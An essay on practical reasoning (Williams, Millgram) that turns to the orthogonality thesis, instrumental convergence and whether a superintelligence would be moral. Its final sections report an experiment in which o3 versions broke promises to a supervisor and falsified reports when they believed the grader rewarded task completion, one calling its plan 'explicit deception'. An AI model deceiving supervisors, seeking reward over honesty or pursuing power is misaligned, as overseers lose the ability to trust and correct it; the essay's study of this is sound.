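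Instrumentalists also risk inventing desires to save their theory. In *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, Millgram imagines someone who sets out to buy a blender and decides on reflection that he wants a food processor. The instrumentalist says that he really wanted a glitzy appliance for the kitchen counter. If he then decides on expensive spices, the instrumentalist says that he really wanted excitement in the kitchen. The instrumentalist ends up saying that he wanted something like happiness, which everybody wants. But the desire for happiness gives no guidance until a person has worked out what happiness would consist in, and the instrumentalist was supposed to explain that reasoning.

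Pleasure is a more definite goal, and the most natural redescription of Michelle's case relies on it. On this account, she wanted pleasure, learned by ordinary induction that reviving plants provides it, and chose her next job accordingly. In *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*, a review of Millgram's 1997 book, Buckareff makes a similar suggestion about beer. Someone who has enjoyed many pints of Guinness predicts that he will enjoy another, and his desire for that sort of beer supplies the motive to drink it. Millgram answers in the book that this only works if the person already has a suitable desire to combine with the prediction, and that people entering a new area of life often have none. Buckareff isn't sure that this answer is adequate, and a general desire for pleasure would seem to combine with any prediction of enjoyment, even in a new situation.

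Millgram's better answer is that pleasure is usually evidence that something is worthwhile, not the goal. People who investigate something tend to gain convictions, but they want the truth. Someone who wanted only convictions could spend his days with people who were good at persuading him, but he would soon stop being convinced, because he would know that his convictions had nothing to do with the truth. Millgram thinks pleasure likewise stops satisfying a person who believes that it no longer responds to anything worthwhile. This is probably too strong, since plenty of people go on enjoying television they consider worthless. Still, Michelle did come to care about trees, whereas a person who cared only about her own enjoyment would happily switch to a pill that produced it.

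Julia Markovits doubts that practical reasoning has an equivalent of observation. Brunero explains in *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons* that she accepts that seeing red gives a person a reason for belief whatever he already believes. The practical equivalent would have to be ends that are uncontroversial and very hard to adopt by mistake, and she thinks there are none. Millgram can reply that observation doesn't have to meet so high a standard either. He admits that people disagree more about what is pleasant than about what they see, which he explains by saying that different things are desirable for different people. That is plausible, but it helps the internalist, because if caring for trees is desirable for Michelle and not for her colleague, the difference may well lie in their motivational sets.

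### Is Williams's argument circular?

If only instrumentalists find Williams's argument convincing, the argument is nearly circular, because they already think that practical reasoning can't lead beyond existing desires. But Williams's broad account of deliberation makes him an unusual instrumentalist, if he is one at all. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* cites him, alongside Aurel Kolnai, as a source for the view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends.

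Williams assumes that deliberation can't lead to a motive unconnected with the agent's present ones. An externalist who believes in practical induction will say that Michelle's deliberation did lead to such a motive, since her new aim came from what happened with the tree and not from her wish to keep costs down. Williams doesn't assume that all reasoning is about means, but his argument still begs the question against this externalist.

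Williams could avoid the charge by accepting practical induction as a form of sound deliberation. Michelle was disposed to enjoy reviving the tree, and S includes dispositions of emotional reaction, so he could say that her reason was internal. He could then accept much of what Millgram wants while remaining an internalist, but he would still have to deny that a man has a reason to be kind if no experience could teach him to value kindness. If Millgram wants to say that even this man has such a reason, he has to return to the idea behind the Archie example, that people can have reasons they are unable to appreciate.

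### Desiring at will

In *Practical Induction*, Millgram also argues directly that desires don't provide reasons by themselves. Someone who reasons from a belief is committed to having some basis for it, and should stop relying on it if the basis turns out to be missing. Millgram thinks the same is true of desires. Their justification depends on feelings of pleasure, which depend on facts about what is desirable.

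If desires needed no such basis, Millgram argues, people could rationally want whatever they liked, whenever they liked. A diner faced with a dull menu could simply decide to crave the soup. We can't do this, and Millgram thinks the obstacle is one of principle. He imagines a pill that removes any physical obstacle to acquiring a desire. A person who knew that his urge for soup came from the pill, and that he had no other reason to have soup, would think it crazy to act on the urge. But Millgram holds that part of what makes something a desire is that the person takes it as a basis for action, so the pill hasn't given him a desire. Instrumentalism implies that the pill could, and Millgram concludes that instrumentalism is false.

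Sydney Shoemaker objected that a person who could change his taste for broccoli at will could also want broccoli at will, so the obstacle to desiring at will is merely empirical. Shemmer (2005), in *Instrumentalism and Desiring at Will*, thinks this concedes too much to Millgram. If someone wants broccoli because he now likes the taste, his desire has a basis, as Millgram says it must.

Shemmer prefers to deny that desiring at will is impossible. If the pill produces a real desire, the instrumentalist should say that the desire gives a reason. If it produces something else, the pill has failed, but this doesn't show that people can't create desires in other ways. He also points out that people often think it reasonable to act on a desire for an expensive gadget, even if they would think the gadget not worth wanting if they didn't already want it.

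The instrumentalist must then explain why people don't acquire desires whenever it is convenient. Shemmer answers that acquiring a desire would be an action like any other, and whether it was rational would depend on the person's other motives. A devoted father who could replace his concern for his children with a passion for soup would have strong reason not to. Shemmer thinks instrumentalists should welcome this conclusion, because it would mean that people could rationally change their basic aims as well as find new means to them.

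Shemmer's reply seems to block the argument, because Millgram's verdict on the pill relies on the claim that a desire needs some further basis, which instrumentalists deny. Yet the verdict is hard to dismiss. Fehige is also reluctant to say that something is dear to a person who is enthusiastic about it only because of a drug, and he is prepared to refine his definition to deal with such cases.

But an instrumentalist can exclude some desires without agreeing with Millgram. Richard Brandt counted only desires that would survive full information. Shemmer imagines someone whose desire to go to the beach passes this test because the weather is nice. The weather alone would give no reason to go to someone who wanted to stay home and drink guava juice, so the desire contributes something that the facts do not. To answer this kind of instrumentalism, Millgram still needs cases like Michelle's,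 in which someone learns from experience what to want and no earlier desire explains what she learned.

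## The paperclip maximizer and whether intelligence limits an agent's goals

If all practical reasoning serves desires the agent already has, then an agent could get better at reasoning without acquiring better aims. Nick Bostrom made a similar claim about artificial agents in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent could have almost any final goal, meaning something it aims at for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. His best-known example is a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

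Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about which agents are possible, not how easy they would be to build.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. He distinguishes this from rationality, because some philosophers expect more of a rational agent. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on whether it is, since the man might still be an excellent planner.

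An obvious objection to the thesis is that a very intelligent agent would come to believe that some things are good, and these beliefs would motivate it. The objection fails if, as David Hume thought, beliefs can't motivate without a desire. But Bostrom says the thesis doesn't depend on Hume, and gives three ways it could hold even if some beliefs do motivate on their own. The agent might have standing desires strong enough to override those beliefs. High intelligence might not produce those beliefs. Or it might be possible to build a highly intelligent system with nothing like human beliefs and desires. He adds that the thesis could hold even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, because a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to understand them that way. These replies make the thesis hard to refute, but they rely heavily on the narrow definition of intelligence.

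### Does the machine have a reason to stop?

Suppose the paperclip maximizer can state every moral truth. When asked whether it may kill people for the iron in their blood, it correctly answers that this would be wrong, then continues with its plan to kill them. Williams and Millgram developed their positions for human beings, so applying them to this machine is an extrapolation.

On Williams's internalism, the machine may have no reason to stop. If making paperclips is the only aim in its subjective motivational set S, sound deliberation would lead it to spare people only if that meant more paperclips. Greater intelligence would make it less likely to overlook a reason, as the man with the glass of petrol does, but all the reasons it found would concern paperclips. A real machine's S, however, could contain more than its designers supposed. If training had left it with some disposition to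 respond to suffering, sound deliberation from that disposition might lead it to stop.

Christine Korsgaard and Michael Smith are internalists too, but they think that any fully rational agent would be moved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Korsgaard holds that a rational agent is consistently motivated by general principles that make up her conception of her practical identity. Smith thinks that if all agents had full information and resolved the conflicts among their desires, they would end up with the same desires. Joyce accepts the rest of Smith's theory but doubts this convergence, because the desires an agent ends up with depend on the ones it started with. The paperclip maximizer strengthens this doubt, since an agent with only one desire has hardly any conflicts to resolve. Bostrom could still accept either theory and keep his thesis, because a brilliant planner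 might fall short of full rationality as Korsgaard and Smith understand it.

An externalist who allows cases like that of Archie, the man too insensitive to see his own reason, can say that the machine has a reason to stop but cannot appreciate it. The machine gives the right answer about killing, but it can't treat people's deaths as counting against its plan. In one respect it is an easier case for the externalist than Archie, because the deaths would still count against the plan if the machine came to care about them, whereas Archie would lose his reason if he became sensitive enough to appreciate it. This kind of externalism fits well with orthogonality, because it accepts that an agent can plan superbly and never respond to some of its reasons.

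A different externalist might count the ability to appreciate reasons as part of intelligence. Someone who believes in practical induction, or learning from experience what matters, could find this natural, since intelligent agents are good at learning. The superintelligence would then see its reason to stop. But to show that it would stop, the externalist would also have to assume that seeing a reason moves an agent strongly enough to outweigh whatever else it wants. Many people, for example, keep smoking even though they see a good reason to quit.

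Neither internalism nor externalism settles by itself whether the orthogonality thesis is true. That depends more on what intelligence includes and on whether an agent that recognizes a reason must be moved by it.

### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct the case as an argument from two premises to the conclusion that AI threatens humanity's existence. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true when read charitably, but that the first is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the second is about instrumental intelligence,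 the ability to find means to a given goal. The argument is invalid if its premises use "intelligence" in these different senses.

They also doubt that either notion of intelligence could support both the claim that machines could become dangerous and the claim that intelligence doesn't limit an agent's goals. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a generally intelligent machine should be able to as well. But a purely instrumental intelligence might never become dangerous. Existing programs play chess and Go better than any human and threaten nobody. To become a threat, such a program would have to reason about things outside the game and work out, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could reason this broadly would never consider whether some things are more important than winning at Go.

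Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a machine whose goal is to win at Go could consider whether anything is more important than winning. If "more important" means more useful for winning at Go, the machine will conclude that nothing is. If it means something else, such as more useful for reducing suffering, the machine can agree that other things reduce suffering more than winning does, and still not care.

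Häggström also thinks that the paperclip maximizer would rarely change its goal after reflecting on it. It needs a standard to judge whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, and its standard is the number of paperclips. One exception would be if a more powerful machine promised to maintain a heap of 100 quadrillion paperclips if the maximizer switched to preserving ecosystems, and threatened to destroy every paperclip it could find otherwise. All of this reasoning is instrumental, so Häggström concludes that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

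This closely resembles Williams's argument about Owen Wingrave, that deliberation has to start from a motive the agent already has, and it is open to the same objection. Anyone who thinks reasoning can lead to new final goals will deny that the machine has to judge every goal by how many paperclips it would produce. Häggström partly concedes this. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine couldn't rise above its narrow outlook, he answered that a machine that did so would never have been a true paperclip maximizer. He later admitted that this answer is a bit circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of that kind are possible.

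Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, challenge a related step by denying that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has. If they are right, the paperclip maximizer could drop its goal without being irrational. But their argument weakens Häggström's prediction less, because a machine that now chooses whatever leads to the most paperclips would still expect a change of goal to result in fewer of them.

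Müller and Cannon are right that Bostrom's definition leaves out something people usually count as intelligence. The human examples show that some general intelligences revise their goals on reflection. But this doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, even if intelligence means general intelligence, because the thesis is false only if nearly every sufficiently intelligent agent would do this and end up with a limited range of goals.

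Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that such an agent would probably become ethical. Even "maximize paperclips" is a vague goal, since it doesn't settle whether staples count, or paperclips too small to hold paper. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so Petersen thinks the machine would have to work out what its final goal is by making its beliefs and goals cohere. He draws here on Millgram's work on practical reasoning, though not for any view about AI. On this account, there is no sharp distinction between choosing means and refining ends, a distinction that matters to Bostrom's definition.

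Coherence might rule out some odd goals. Petersen cites Sharon Street's version of Parfit's example, in which a woman called Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic. She knows she will want to cancel on the day, so she has to find a way to force herself to go, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her there. A paperclip maximizer has no such conflict, because its goal doesn't change from day to day. Petersen himself mentions Allan Gibbard's objection to Korsgaard, that a Caligula who sought to maximize suffering could be thoroughly coherent.

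Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, it doesn't follow that a machine with strange goals would be dangerous. Bostrom's argument for danger also relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as acquiring resources. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin grants orthogonality but challenges instrumental convergence by asking what it takes for an act to promote a goal. The natural answer, that the act must make success more likely, needs a baseline for comparison. Suppose a letter to either the head of department or the dean would certainly get Artie a job, and he will write to the dean if he doesn't write to the head. Writing to the head obviously promotes his goal, even though his chances would be the same if he didn't.

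Sharadin's solution is that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. Writing to the head promotes Artie's goal compared with writing to the college president, who would turn him down. The claim that seizing vast resources promotes almost any goal is then incomplete without a specified alternative, and Sharadin thinks this undermines the case for danger. The demand for an alternative is reasonable but seems easy to meet for the paperclip maximizer. If the maximizer could take all the world's iron, doing so would probably lead to more paperclips than its other options. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

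### Would knowing what is right move the machine?

Häggström accepts that his reply to Müller and Cannon would mostly fail if three claims were all true: there are objective moral truths (moral realism), a sufficiently intelligent agent could know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that an act is morally required is motivated to do it (motivational internalism). Together, these claims seem to imply that a superintelligence would know the moral truths and be motivated to act on them. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that was a genuine moral agent would align with objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to.

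Williams's internalism is a different thesis, about having reasons rather than making moral judgements. Someone could accept it and hold that the machine judges killing to be wrong, is unmoved, and has no reason to stop. It is also possible to reject Williams's thesis but hold that nobody can sincerely judge killing to be wrong without being moved.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung points out that the premises are fairly popular among specialists. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 65.35% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88% towards anti-realism. They were more evenly divided on motivation, with 41.18% for internalism and 44.80% for externalism. If the two questions were independent, about 27% would accept both realism and internalism. The true figure is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than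 others to be externalists.

Many internalists also accept only a weaker claim, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. But Dung argues that the conclusion doesn't follow even from the strong version. He considers amoralists, people who understand moral theory very well but don't care about it, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice. Strong internalists usually accept that such a professor could exist but deny that she sincerely judges acts to be wrong, perhaps because she uses the word "wrong" only for what other people call wrong. Dung says this is "not comforting", because if a superintelligence declares that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, strong internalism implies only that the declaration was not a sincere moral judgement.

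A realist could answer that the machine then fails to know something, and so isn't as intelligent as we supposed. Dung responds that amoralists don't lack intelligence; their supposed judgements just don't have the right effect on their motives. That is plausible for the professor who uses "wrong" in other people's sense. It is less clearly right if, as another account Dung mentions has it, amoralists aren't fully competent with moral terms, since that sounds like an intellectual failing. But even if the realist is right about this, it follows only that the machine is less intelligent than we supposed. It could still be just as good at making paperclips and at defeating anyone who tried to stop it.

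The argument in *Against Coercion* has a similar gap, because it depends heavily on what makes an AI a genuine moral agent. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) proposes that an AI has an ethics of its own only if it can work out moral principles for itself, intends to do what is right by those principles, and can revise them on reflection. Lu thinks current language models do none of this, no matter how good their moral advice is. If a genuine moral agent has to intend to do what is right, it is unsurprising that such an AI would try to be moral. But a superintelligence might not be a moral agent in this sense.

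### Goals in trained systems

Dung also gives a more empirical argument for orthogonality. Developers train most leading AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to score higher on a reward function. Dung suggests that the reward function determines the system's final goal, at least if having a goal just means behaving in a certain pattern. And a system can become excellent at optimizing almost any reward function, even a silly one. For example, some programs have learned to move in endless circles in a video game because that earned the most reward. Dung admits that this might not extend to a superintelligence, since perhaps only some reward functions can produce a wide range of real-world abilities.

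In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI published evidence that bears on this argument. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examines whether reinforcement learning makes a model do whatever it thinks will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of a version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leaders insist on honesty. They trained another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its coding task.

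The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that a version of the model from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers found a similar pattern when the model had to decide whether to falsify regulatory reports. They also tested harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, but the trend was weak or mixed on some of them.

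These results support Dung's view that an agent can understand morality without being motivated to act on it. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a striking example, the late version writes that the company's leaders treat any broken promise as a serious failure. It describes its own plan as "explicit deception" and goes ahead with it. It somewhat resembles the paperclip maximizer that gives the right answer about killing, although o3 is not a superintelligence and nobody has shown that it makes sincere moral judgements.

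The same work counts against Dung's claim that the reward function determines the final goal. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that cares about the developers' wishes and one that cares about the grader's verdict behave identically, so the reward function can't distinguish them. Højmark and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a program was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level. The program learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Their test also doesn't show whether o3 wanted the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several similar motivations are at least as plausible as reward-seeking.

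This is a bigger problem for Dung's argument than for the orthogonality thesis. If the same training could produce equally capable models with different final goals, then capability does not determine a model's final goal. But developers can't choose a final goal just by choosing a reward function, so the experiments don't show that they could give a capable system any goal they wanted.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they absorb human values from the same texts that give them their knowledge. Without such values, he thinks, an intelligent system couldn't tell what was relevant and would face more possibilities than any computer could examine. This may well be a reason to doubt that anyone will build a pure paperclip maximizer out of a language model. But o3 had also learned from human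 writing, and its late version still broke most of its promises when it thought the grader would reward that. Heylighen himself says the real challenge is making sure language models apply the ethical values they have learned.
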